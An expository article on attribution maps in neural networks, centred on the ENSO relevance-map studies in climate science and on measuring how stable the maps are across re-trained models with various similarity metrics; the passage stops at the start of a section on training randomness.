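# Attribution maps as evidence that a neural network has learned a physical mechanism: their stability across re-trainings and what they can show

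## From an attribution map to a claim about physics

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the function's output matches known answers on a set of examples. The trained network may predict very well while its makers have little idea how, because a single weight has no obvious meaning. An attribution map is a partial explanation of one prediction. It gives each input (a pixel of an X-ray, a grid cell of a weather map, a variable in a table) a score that represents how much that input mattered to the prediction. Papers also call it a saliency map, relevance map or heatmap.

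Engineers use attribution maps to debug networks. Some scientists train a network on physical or medical data, see a familiar pattern in its map, and conclude that the network has learned the real process behind the data. This practice has a short and well-documented history in climate science, where the familiar pattern is often a patch of warm water in the Pacific.

### The tropical Pacific on a relevance map

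The El Niño–Southern Oscillation (ENSO) is a cycle in which the surface of the tropical Pacific swings every few years between a warm phase, El Niño, and a cold phase, La Niña. It shifts weather around the globe. Barnes, Toms and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Opportunities for Skillful Weather Prediction with Interpretable Neural Networks*, trained a small network to use this influence for prediction. From one month of global sea-surface temperature anomalies (departures from normal) on a grid of 4,050 cells, the network predicted whether the air near Seattle would be warmer or colder than normal three months later. On 168 months not used in training, it was right 62% of the time, and 82% of the time on the tenth of its predictions with the highest output probability. The team averaged the relevance maps for 63 confident and correct predictions, and the ENSO region stood out in the result.

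The abstract presents such regions as insight into "the physical mechanisms that lead to enhanced weather predictability", but the closing remarks concede that the method "alone does not account for causation". Most of the difficulty is in justifying a claim about mechanisms with a method that does not establish causation by itself.

This research programme comes from *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences* (Toms, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2019), which proposed that interpreting a network could itself be the scientific result, with the prediction as a means to it. Geoscientists had mostly used interpretation to check that a network was right for the right reasons. The paper first tested the idea on cases where the answer was known. In the simpler case, a network with two hidden layers of eight units each classified monthly sea-surface temperature maps as El Niño or La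 Niña, and it got all 168 test months right. Relevance was concentrated in the tropical Pacific and moved between the central and eastern Pacific depending on which kind of El Niño was occurring.

This is an easy test, because the label comes from an index that averages sea-surface temperature over one box in the tropical Pacific, so high relevance there is close to what correct classification requires. Toms and colleagues also compared the network with a regression method that scored 81.5%, and they took the gap as a sign that nonlinearity matters for describing the spatial structure of ENSO. That inference looks weak, because an average over a box is a linear function of the input, and a linear model that weighted the box evenly should also come close to a perfect score. The gap may be due more to how they built the regression than to nonlinearity in ENSO.

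Their second network predicted the sign of the temperature anomaly at a point near the west coast of North America 60 days ahead with 67% accuracy. Its maps marked the tropical Pacific and the North Pacific, which earlier studies had both identified as sources of seasonal predictability. As the lead time shrank to zero, the network's maps came to mark mainly the North Pacific, while regression maps still marked the tropics. Toms and colleagues concluded from this that the North Pacific is the main influence on temperatures along that coast at the same moment, and that the tropical Pacific is the source of the long-range predictability.

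Barnes, Toms and colleagues (2020), in *Indicator patterns of forced change learned by an artificial neural network*, went on to a problem without a known answer. They trained a network on simulations from 29 climate models, covering 1920 to 2099, to identify the year of a temperature map. The simulations share roughly the same greenhouse gases and aerosols but differ in their physics and random weather, so the network could succeed only by learning patterns of change common to most of them. The team read the high-relevance regions as "reliable indicators" of human-driven change. Eastern China stood out around the turn of the century, which they put down to cooling by aerosol pollution. The Arctic warms fastest but did not stand out, because its year-to-year variability and the disagreement between models are also large.

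The network infers the year from temperature, although it is emissions, changing over the years, that affect temperature. The attribution map marks places, such as eastern China, where temperature helps the network identify the year. It identifies only the location; the aerosol explanation came from separate atmospheric research and may well be correct.

### How the scores are computed

Write $f(x)$ for the network's output (one number, such as the score for "warm") and $x_i$ for the $i$-th input. The oldest and simplest map is the gradient,

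$$R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},$$

the rate at which the output would change if input $i$ changed slightly. It measures sensitivity. The other methods below mostly aim at contribution, the share of the output that comes from input $i$. The cheapest of them multiplies the gradient by the input:

$$R_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

An input of zero then scores zero, so the method measures every input against an all-zero reference, called a baseline. Zero is a reasonable baseline for temperature anomalies, where it means "normal for this place", but other baselines are possible.

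In a nonlinear network the gradient at one point can mislead, since the output may have levelled off there. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, which the user picks, to the actual input:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t\,(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

Occlusion needs no gradients. It replaces one input (or one patch of an image) with a neutral value, here zero, and records the drop in output:

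$$R_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i = 0).$$

SHAP extends the same idea to combinations of inputs, using the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ inputs and $f_S$ the output when only the inputs in a subset $S$ keep their real values and the rest take baseline values. Then

$$R_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f_{S\cup\{i\}} - f_S\big].$$

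The attribution for input $i$ is the change in the output when that input is revealed, averaged over every possible order of revealing the inputs one at a time. The number of subsets doubles with each added input, so people use approximations for something as large as a climate map.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method in all the Pacific examples above, works backwards through the network. It starts with the output value as the relevance of the output unit and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each of their shares in turn, down to the inputs. In the basic rule, a unit $j$ with relevance $R_j$ passes relevance to the units $i$ beneath it in proportion to what each of them fed into it:

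$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj} + b_j}\,R_j,$$

where $a_i$ is the activity of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ the weight of the connection and $b_j$ a constant. There are many variants. Toms and colleagues kept only the positive weights and constants in the upper layers, and for the last step, down to the sea-surface temperatures, they used a rule that divides relevance according to the squared weights $w_{ij}^2$ alone.

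That last rule does not use the input value. With eight units in the first hidden layer, every map the trained network can produce is therefore a weighted sum of eight fixed patterns, and only the weighting changes from month to month. The shift of relevance between the central and eastern Pacific is a change in that weighting. The eight patterns come from a single training run.

Grad-CAM, which is common in medical imaging, applies to convolutional networks. These build up an image's description in feature maps, coarse grids $A^k$ that record how strongly some learned pattern $k$ occurs at each position $(u,v)$. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the output over each grid, which has $Z$ positions, uses the average as that grid's weight, adds the grids up and sets negative values to zero:

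$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad R_{uv} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{uv}\Big).$$

The result is a blurred patch at the resolution of the grid, which software then stretches over the original image.

### Sensitivity and contribution

A model with two inputs shows why it matters which of these quantities a map displays. Suppose a forecast of the air temperature anomaly in a coastal city is

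$$f = 2\,x_A + 0.5\,x_B,$$

where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the temperature anomalies of two ocean regions. This month region A is 0.1 °C above normal and region B is 2 °C above normal, so the forecast is 1.2 °C above normal.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly this month | 0.1 °C | 2.0 °C |
| Sensitivity (gradient) | 2.0 °C per °C | 0.5 °C per °C |
| Contribution, baseline "both normal" | 0.2 °C | 1.0 °C |
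| Contribution, baseline "A 1 °C colder than normal, B 2 °C warmer" | 2.2 °C | 0 °C |

A gradient map would show region A as four times as important as region B. A contribution map with normal conditions as the baseline would show B as five times as important as A. Input times gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion, SHAP and basic LRP all give these contributions here, because the model is linear and has no constant term. Changing the baseline makes A more important again. All of these maps are correct. The forecast would respond most to a small change in A, while most of this month's warmth comes from B.

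The gap can be just as wide in a realistic setting. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, generated a million artificial sea-surface temperature maps and an outcome for each. The outcome was a sum of one nonlinear term per grid cell, so every cell's true contribution was known. A network learned the sum almost perfectly. Over 100,000 test maps, the gradient's average correlation with the true contributions was close to zero, while input times gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and basic LRP averaged about 0.8. Real climates have interactions between cells, which this outcome lacked, so 0.8 is probably optimistic. The gradient measures sensitivity rather than contribution, so its near-zero correlation is not a fault in the method. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable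 artificial intelligence methods*, note that sensitivity has units of output per unit of input, while contribution has units of output.

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, found the same split in a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a three-equation textbook example of chaos. When signs were included, the gradient scores were almost uncorrelated with those from input times gradient and LRP (correlations between −0.08 and 0.02). Integrated gradients and SHAP, which both measure contributions from a baseline the user chooses, formed a separate cluster. A statement such as "the tropical Pacific mattered most" is therefore incomplete without the method and, for contributions, the baseline.

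### Explaining the model, or learning about the world

*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes model audit, which examines how a particular model arrives at its outputs, from scientific inference, which uses the model to learn about the phenomenon that produced the data. Much of the literature conflates these two aims.

In classical statistics, describing the model and describing the phenomenon are nearly the same thing. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a linear model that predicts Portuguese pupils' mathematics grades from their grades in Portuguese. Its slope, 0.77 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91, describes how strongly the pupils' two grades go together. A three-layer network given all the available information about each pupil cut the squared error on test data from 16.0 to 8.9.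 But none of its weights represents anything about the pupils, because the effect of each weight depends on all the others. Only the network as a whole represents the phenomenon. They therefore propose analysing the whole function, using methods designed to produce results that describe the probability of the outcome given the inputs. Even then, they argue, the result is an association. Interpreting it as a cause requires assumptions that neither the network nor the interpretation method supplies.

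Claims about what a network "has learned" tend to slide over this point, and three terms help to pin it down.

A mechanism is the physical process that produces an outcome, specified well enough to say what would happen if part of it changed. During El Niño, unusually warm water moves tropical rainfall eastward. The heat released by that rainfall sets off large atmospheric waves that bend the winds carrying mild or cold air to North America. Someone who knows this mechanism can say what should happen to a Seattle winter without the warm water if everything else stayed the same.

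A shortcut is a regularity that predicts the outcome in the training data but is not part of the mechanism, and may fail elsewhere. Global warming can create one. Oceans and air have both warmed since 1950, so a network could learn that a generally warm ocean indicates a recent year, and that a recent year indicates a warm Seattle. It would score well over several decades without learning anything about ENSO, but would not help distinguish one winter from the next. In the Seattle study, Barnes and colleagues guarded against this by subtracting a linear trend from every grid cell, which removes the warming to a first approximation.

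A proxy is an input that is correlated with a cause and can stand in for it in prediction. In the El Niño classifier of Toms and colleagues, some relevance fell on the North Pacific, outside the box that defines the label. They suggest that this happened because the region has a well-known correlation with the tropical signal, which would make it a proxy. In their forecasts for the west coast, they treated the same region as an influence in its own right. Both interpretations are plausible, and both rest on earlier oceanography, because the map would show high relevance in the North Pacific in either case.

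### Four premises

The route from "the map shows the tropical Pacific" to "the network has learned how El Niño works" passes through four premises.

1. **Stability.** The map reflects the data and not one training run. If someone trained the network again, with another seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights), another architecture or another sample of data, the map would come out much the same.
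2. **Faithfulness.** The map reports what this network's output really depends on.
3. **Discrimination.** A network that used a shortcut would have given a different map.
4. **Mechanism.** A network that relies on the right inputs has thereby learned the process that connects them to the outcome.

An attribution map used to explain one model must be faithful to that model, but it need not be stable across re-trainings. Suppose a forecasting centre wants to know why its network predicted a warm winter. If a network trained from another seed would have reached the same forecast by a different route, its map should be different, but the first map would still explain the centre's forecast. An auditor who wants to rule out a shortcut also needs discrimination, but only for the network being audited.

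Learning about the phenomenon is more demanding, and how much more depends on the claim. Suppose a network predicts well on new data, and a faithful map shows that its skill comes from the tropical Pacific. That one network is enough to show that the tropical Pacific carries usable information about the outcome. Scientists usually want to claim more, such as that this region is the dominant source of predictability or that another region does not matter. These claims also require the map to be stable across re-trainings, because an equally accurate network with a different map would contradict them. Whether two maps differ enough to contradict each other depends on the measure of agreement. A claim about mechanism requires all four premises.

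A map that looks physically familiar is not enough to show that a network has learned the mechanism. Mamalakis and colleagues warn in their 2022 paper that an explanation can make physical sense to a scientist without being the strategy the network uses. A map can also reflect the network's strategy but make little physical sense, as when a good model uses an input unrelated to the outcome to cancel noise in another input. It is just as hard to tell from a map alone which of several possible mechanisms the network learned. If the Seattle team had left the warming trend in the data, a network that picked up the trend from tropical Pacific temperatures would also have produced high relevance in the tropical Pacific. Detrending the data protects their result from that particular shortcut.

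The mechanism premise does not follow from a map of where the relevant inputs lie, because the map does not show what the network does with them. The network could attach the wrong sign to a temperature anomaly or respond to it far too strongly. The Lorenz-63 experiment of Higgs and colleagues shows that a network can forecast well even when its responses are wrong. The system has only three variables, all of which appear in the equations, so the network could hardly rely on the wrong inputs. Its forecasts explained 99.99% of the variance, but its sensitivities agreed least with those of the true equations in the calm regions of the system, where the forecasts were best. Small errors do not grow there, and many wrong response patterns forecast almost equally well.

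The climate studies tested some of this. In the year-prediction study, Barnes and colleagues trained their network 21 times, with different starting weights and different splits of the climate models. For temperature, every network's predicted years for real observations correlated above 0.9 with the true years. They chose the training settings partly for accuracy and partly for interpretable patterns, and they report that their conclusions hold under other settings. But they compared the 21 networks by their predictions. The published relevance maps for each variable come from one trained network, and networks that agree on the year can still have different maps.

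## What it means for a map to be stable, and how this is measured

To compare their 21 networks' relevance maps as well as the predicted years, Barnes and colleagues would have had to choose which maps to compare and how to score their similarity. Both choices can change the result substantially.

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, write a trained network as $f_{T(\theta_0, D)}$, where $\theta_0$ is the random starting weights, $D$ is the training data and $T$ is the training procedure, which includes random choices such as the order of the examples. An attribution method $S$ turns this network and an input $x$ into a map. Stability across re-trainings is how closely these maps agree when $\theta_0$, $T$, $D$ or the architecture of $f$ changes while $x$ and $S$ stay the same. A climate scientist wants the map to depend on the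 input and on the process that produced the data. Woerl and colleagues call influences such as the architecture and the starting weights extrinsic because they are unrelated to the phenomenon being studied.

### Other reasons for a map to change

Maps also vary when nobody has re-trained anything, and papers use the words "stable" and "robust" for these cases too.

A map can be tested for stability under a small change to the input. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) added faint random noise to photographs and recomputed each network's gradient map, both for ordinary networks and for "robust" ones trained to ignore small pixel changes. The rank correlation between the maps before and after the noise was about 36 times higher for the robust networks. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, it must have been below 0.03 for the ordinary ones. This test concerns a single network, so a network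 whose map barely changes under noise can still have a quite different map from its re-trained copy.

Some attribution methods involve randomness, so their maps can change even when the network doesn't. LIME hides random combinations of image patches and estimates each patch's importance from the network's outputs. Meaningful Perturbation searches for the smallest blur that destroys the network's prediction, and users often start the search from a random mask. Bansal and colleagues ran both methods with different seeds on 1,735 photographs while keeping the network fixed. They tested two ordinary networks and compared maps from the same network on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.56 for one network and 0.59 for the other with LIME, and 0.72 and 0.74 with Meaningful Perturbation. If a researcher re-trained a network, ran LIME with a new seed and found a similarity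 of 0.57 between the old and new maps, this would be no evidence that the two networks differ.

An attribution map can change more with the method's settings than with the random seed. Occlusion with a sliding patch, for example, requires a patch size. Bansal and colleagues found that for an image of a tennis ball 84 pixels wide, patches of up to 29 pixels gave a blank map, because hiding so little of the ball barely changed the output. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, large patches marked a region bigger than the ball.

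Two methods can give conflicting maps for the same network, as the gradient and input times gradient did on the Lorenz-63 system. A comparison of re-trained networks should therefore use the same method and settings for every network. The gradient, input times gradient and LRP have no random step, so running any of them twice on one network gives the same map.

### Separating the network's randomness from the method's

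SHAP usually has a random step. Common software averages the outputs over a random sample of the data, called the background, instead of using a single baseline. Drawing a new sample therefore slightly changes what the scores measure.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, studied this with two seeds, one that controlled training (the model seed) and one that controlled the choice of background (the explainer seed). They held one seed fixed and varied the other over five runs, then compared all ten pairs of runs for each person in a test set. They tested five kinds of model, from decision trees to neural networks, on four datasets with 8 to 16 inputs. Two were small (392 medical records and 988 loan applications) and two were large (about 45,000 people each). The background had 100 rows, as is common in the official SHAP tutorials.

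On the small tables, changing the model seed generally caused more disagreement than changing the background, which fits the idea that a small training set leaves more to chance. The reverse was true on the large tables, so anyone who changed both seeds at once there could easily have mistaken noise from SHAP for differences between the networks.

This noise was large. With the trained network held fixed, a new background changed the three top-ranked inputs in 28% of comparisons on the loan applications, 30% on the medical records, 24% on the income data and 49% on the large credit table. On that table, the top-ranked input differed between two runs 43% of the time. Enlarging the background from 100 to 1,600 rows reduced changes in the top three from 49% to 19%.

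Hwang and colleagues also tried replacing the random sample with 100 representative points found by clustering. Repeated runs then agreed closely with each other, but their results differed from those SHAP gives with the full training data as background, which are presumably what most users want. For a decision tree on the large credit table, the top three features differed from the full-data result in 89% of comparisons with clustered points, against 6% with random samples.

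The separation is imperfect because with 16 inputs, as in the loan applications, the software also sampled which combinations of inputs to reveal, and the explainer seed did not control that sampling. But the design can be used for any method with a random step. Running the method several times on one network shows how much disagreement the method itself produces, and only disagreement beyond that amount can be attributed to the networks.

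### Which networks it is fair to compare

A badly trained network will often have a different map from a well-trained one, and no one would be troubled by this. The worrying case is two networks that the data cannot tell apart. The Rashomon set makes this precise. The statistician Leo Breiman brought the name into the field in 2001, from the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, define it for a family of models $\mathcal{F}$, an error measure $L$ on data not used in training, and a tolerance $\epsilon$:

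$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon = \Big\{ f \in \mathcal{F} \;:\; L(f) \le \min_{g\in\mathcal{F}} L(g) + \epsilon \Big\}.$$

Nobody can list this set for a neural network, so Apicella and colleagues trained 100 networks per condition and kept those within $\epsilon$ of the best of the 100, which they call the empirical Rashomon set. This set omits any equally accurate models that ordinary training never produces, so agreement within it is an optimistic estimate of agreement within the full set.

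Apicella and colleagues tried tolerances from 0.001 to 0.03. One of their test sets has about 1,560 recordings of spoken letters. On that set, a tolerance of 0.001 admits only networks that make at most one more mistake than the best, so which networks qualify is partly luck. A tolerance of 0.03 allows up to 46 more mistakes, so some of the difference between maps might reflect a real difference in the networks' quality.

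Two networks with similar overall accuracy can still give different answers for the same input. If one classifies a photograph as a cat and the other as a dog, their maps should differ because they explain different decisions. Apicella and colleagues therefore compare maps only between networks that predict the same class for the input. This is sensible, but it excludes the inputs on which the networks disagree, which are probably the hard ones, so a study should also report how many inputs it excluded. For networks that forecast a number, the natural equivalent is to compare maps only when the outputs are within a stated distance of each other.

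The maps must also explain the same output. A classifier computes a raw score $z_i$ for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities $p_i$. As Woerl and colleagues show, the gradients are related by

$$\nabla p_i = p_i\Big(\nabla z_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j\Big),$$

which approaches zero as $p_i$ approaches 0 or 1. With two classes, the right-hand side is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the difference between the logits. A network that is 90% sure then has a gradient map 90 times as strong as one that is 99.9% sure, even if their logits respond to the input identically. Comparing gradients of the logits avoids this.

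### Measures of agreement

Woerl and colleagues treat the maps of many re-trained networks as repeated measurements. For one input, let $\mu$ be the mean map over $n$ networks and $\sigma$ the map of standard deviations, computed pixel by pixel. The signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}, \qquad \lVert v\rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i v_i^2}.$$

They obtained an average of 0.59 for gradient maps from 30 image classifiers with similar accuracy. To see what this means for two individual networks, suppose that each map is $\mu$ plus independent noise. The typical cosine similarity between two maps (their correlation without subtracting the means) is then about

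$$\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\sigma\rVert^2} = \frac{\mathrm{SNR}^2}{1+\mathrm{SNR}^2},$$

which is 0.26 for an SNR of 0.59. The floor is not zero. An average of $n$ maps of pure noise still has a norm of about $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{n}$, so 30 completely unrelated maps would give an SNR of about 0.18.

The SNR does not distinguish fine speckle, which a reader would ignore, from a bright patch that moves from one object to another. Woerl and colleagues therefore checked it against structural similarity (SSIM), the measure behind the LIME figures above. SSIM compares two maps $a$ and $b$ in small windows and averages the results. In each window,

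$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\bar a\,\bar b + c_1)(2 s_{ab} + c_2)}{(\bar a^2+\bar b^2+c_1)(s_a^2+s_b^2+c_2)},$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the means, $s_a^2$ and $s_b^2$ the variances, $s_{ab}$ the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ small constants that prevent division by zero. If both maps are blank in a window, only the constants remain and the score is a perfect 1. Two maps that are mostly empty can therefore have a high SSIM even if their few bright spots lie in different places.

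Pixel correlation is more familiar:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}.$$

A few extreme pixels can dominate the Pearson correlation between two maps. Spearman's rank correlation avoids this by applying the same formula to the pixels' ranks, but it gives the order of thousands of near-zero pixels as much weight as the order of the important ones. Both correlations have an expected value of zero for unrelated maps.

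For either correlation, the researcher must choose between signed scores and absolute values. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top. Maps from integrated gradients and input times gradient still looked much like the originals, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost at once. With absolute values, two maps agree if they mark the same places, even if warm water there raises one network's forecast and lowers the other's. This test may be enough for a claim about where the predictive information lies, but it is too lenient for a claim about mechanism.

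Many readers look only at the brightest parts of a map, and top-$k$ overlap scores just those. If $I_k(a)$ is the set of the $k$ inputs with the highest scores in map $a$, then

$$S_k = \frac{|I_k(a)\cap I_k(b)|}{k}.$$

Hwang and colleagues used a related measure, the Jaccard distance. It is one minus the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of inputs two sets share divided by the number that appear in either set. If two top-three lists share two inputs, their overlap is 67% but their Jaccard similarity is 50%, so figures from the two measures are not comparable.

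The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion about stability. In the SHAP experiments, up to 49% of top-three lists changed between two runs, but in the same comparisons the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between the scores practically never exceeded the reference level that Hwang and colleagues had set for it. A tiny numerical change is enough to reorder inputs with nearly equal scores. These explanations are therefore stable enough for someone who needs approximate scores, but not for someone who acts on the top three.

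### What an overlap of 30% is worth

Suppose two networks classify the same small colour image, which has 3,072 input values, and someone compares the top 10% of each map, 307 values. They share 30%. If both selections were random, each of the 307 values in one map would have a 10% chance of also being in the other, so the expected overlap would be 10%. A simple correction rescales the result so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1:

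$$\frac{0.30-0.10}{1-0.10} \approx 0.22.$$

The networks' maps overlap more than random selections would, but the overlap is less than a quarter of the way from chance to full agreement. The overlap expected by chance rises with the fraction of each map selected, so a 30% overlap between the top 25% of two maps would be barely better than chance.

Two random selections of 10% of the values are expected to overlap by about 10% whether the input is large or small, though Apicella and colleagues suggest that incidental agreement is likelier among 307 values than among the handful in the top 10% of a small table. Chance overlap varies more for a small table. With 307 out of 3,072 values, it is rarely more than about three percentage points from 10%. With two out of 21 inputs, it can only be 0, 50% or 100%, and about one in five pairs of random selections share at least one input. For a small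 table, the overlap is therefore not very informative unless it is averaged over many pairs and many rows.

The floor of 10% also assumes that a map could be bright anywhere. Photographers usually put the object in the middle, and networks may favour the middle for any photograph. If both maps choose their top pixels at random, but only from a central region, the expected overlap is much higher:

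| Where the top 10% can fall | Overlap expected by chance | An overlap of 30%, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the image | 10% | 0.22 |
| The central half of the area | 20% | 0.13 |
| The central quarter of the area | 40% | −0.17 |

In the last row, an overlap of 30% is worse than chance.

Shared borders and blank regions also inflate correlations between maps. Land has no sea-surface temperature, so on an ocean map both networks may have a score of zero for every land cell. Suppose land covers a third of the grid, and the scores elsewhere are positive, unrelated between the networks, and have a standard deviation equal to their mean. The zeros alone produce a correlation of 0.25. Excluding the land cells removes this correlation.

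Smooth or coarse maps also tend to be more similar to each other. If two maps share a broad pattern but each has its own fine noise of equal variance, the correlation between their pixels is 0.5. Averaging over blocks of four by four pixels cancels most of the noise and raises the correlation to 0.94. Such averaging is legitimate if the claim concerns broad regions, but the same effect makes it unfair to compare the stability of a coarse method such as Grad-CAM with that of a pixel-level gradient. Smoothing can even make maps from different models more similar. Bansal and colleagues compared an ordinary network with a robust one, whose accuracy was almost 20 points lower. When they smoothed the ordinary network's gradient map by averaging over many noisy copies of the image, it became up to 1.4 times as similar to the robust network's map.

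Two controls reveal much of this false agreement. One is to compare one network's map for an image with another network's map for a different image. Any similarity between them comes from features common to many maps, such as borders and a bias toward the centre. If two networks' maps agree no better for the same image than for different ones, their agreement isn't specific to that image, though it could still support a claim about a region that matters in every case.

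The other control uses untrained networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, so any agreement between their maps for one input must come from the input, the architecture or the method. Methods that multiply by the input especially need this check, because the image is a factor in every map. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), the map from input times gradient still showed a handwritten 3 when the network had been fitted to randomised data. The higher of the two control scores can then replace 10% in the correction above.

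### The networks or the method

Even with good controls, a low stability score alone cannot establish why the maps disagree. For example, the outputs of two models of one input, $f(x)$ and $g(x) = f(x) + 0.001\sin(1000x)$, never differ by more than 0.001, so for almost any purpose they are the same model. But their slopes can differ by as much as 1, so their gradient maps may disagree completely. Occlusion compares outputs, so its scores for the two models would differ by at most 0.002.

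Both methods are correct about these models, and neither involves randomness. One could attribute the disagreement between the gradients to the models, whose slopes do differ, or to the gradient method, which picks up a ripple of no practical importance. A measure of agreement is calculated from the two maps alone, so it is the same under either explanation. Apicella and colleagues therefore treat low overlap as evidence that two networks base a shared prediction on different inputs, but not as conclusive evidence that they work by different causal mechanisms. High agreement is just as ambiguous, because a method whose maps mostly reproduce the input will produce it for any pair of networks.

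## Agreement between re-trained models on standard images and tables

Most research on re-training uses small public datasets, because a single comparison can require training a hundred networks. Three such experiments seem to conflict. Woerl and colleagues found signal-to-noise ratios that imply a cosine similarity of only about 0.26 between the gradient maps of two image classifiers trained from different seeds. Apicella and colleagues found that, at least for tabular data, agreement depends on which random choice in training changes. In April 2026, researchers studying how people judge AI-generated images reported correlations as high as 0.99 between maps from different seeds, but under one of their methods, maps from most pairs of architectures had near-zero correlations.

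### Thirty classifiers with nearly equal accuracy

Woerl and colleagues trained 30 copies of ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, on Imagenette, a collection of photographs in ten classes such as golf balls, churches and parachutes. The copies differed in their starting weights and in the order of their training photographs. Their accuracy ranged from 87.4% to 89.1%, so most users would treat them as interchangeable. Yet the signal-to-noise ratio of their gradient maps averaged 0.59, so the noise was about 70% larger than the signal. The team also tested two deeper networks, VGG19 and ResNet101, and a second dataset of tiny photographs, CIFAR-10. Across the six combinations of network and dataset, the average ratio was between 0.44 and 0.59.

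Some classes had higher ratios than others, but the team found no correlation between an image's ratio and the quality of the networks' predictions for it. So keeping only confident predictions, as the Seattle study did, would probably not have made these maps more stable.

The team also inspected the maps by eye to check whether the noise was only fine speckle. For one photograph of a golf ball, the areas that individual networks marked barely overlapped. The team chose such examples for contrast, so they show that large differences occur but not how often. The fast training schedule might also have caused the disagreement, so the team trained thirty more networks with a slower, more conventional method. These were slightly less accurate and had a ratio of 0.79, which is better but still below 1.

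Other attribution methods gave the following ratios on Imagenette. The last column converts the ResNet18 ratio into the approximate cosine similarity between two networks' maps.

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 | Similarity of two ResNet18 maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
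| DeepLIFT | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| LIME | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.25 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 | 0.85 |

SmoothGrad, which the team applied to integrated gradients, averages maps over many noisy copies of the input. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input and passes the differences back to the inputs. The figures for SmoothGrad and LIME come from only 50 images, so small differences in those rows mean little.

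SHAP had the lowest ratio for every network on both datasets, despite its strong theoretical justification. Woerl and colleagues suggest that a method very specific to the features each model uses would also make the differences between models more visible. That is plausible, but some of the noise in the SHAP and LIME rows may come from the random steps in those methods. The team doesn't report how much a single network's maps vary from one run to the next, so this possibility remains open.

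Grad-CAM was the only method with a ratio clearly above 1, and its low resolution is one of at least two features that favour it. By its top layer, a standard ResNet18 has shrunk each side of the image 32-fold, so a photograph 128 pixels wide becomes a 4 by 4 grid. The intermediate layer has a 16 by 16 grid. The ratio is 2.36 for the top layer, 1.17 for the intermediate layer and 0.59 for the full-resolution gradient. This pattern is consistent with coarse maps hiding fine disagreement, although the layers also differ in what they represent.

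The other is that standard Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so the average of many maps is positive wherever any of them is, even if the maps have nothing in common. If the standard deviation in each cell equalled the mean, unrelated maps would have a ratio of 1. Comparing maps of different images would show how much of Grad-CAM's lead comes from this, but the paper reports no such control. Even with Grad-CAM, the team found pairs of maps different enough to suggest different interpretations.

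Agreement also depends on the network's design. Woerl and colleagues trained 20 networks for each of many designs on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. The designs had one to four convolutional layers and 4 to 128 filters. More filters raised the ratio, roughly in proportion to the square root of their number, and more layers lowered it. Adding nonlinear steps lowered it by far the most. The most stable designs were linear ones with one or two layers, and the simplest of these have a single best solution that every training run moves toward. Changing the method that keeps activity within a stable range during training had almost no effect (0.694 against 0.702).

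These results are awkward for anyone who trains a deep network because they consider a linear model too simple. The nonlinearity that lets the network fit more complicated relationships also makes its gradient map depend more on the seed.

### Starting weights, data order and dropout

Training involves several random choices, including the starting weights and the order in which the examples arrive in small batches. Many networks also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them.

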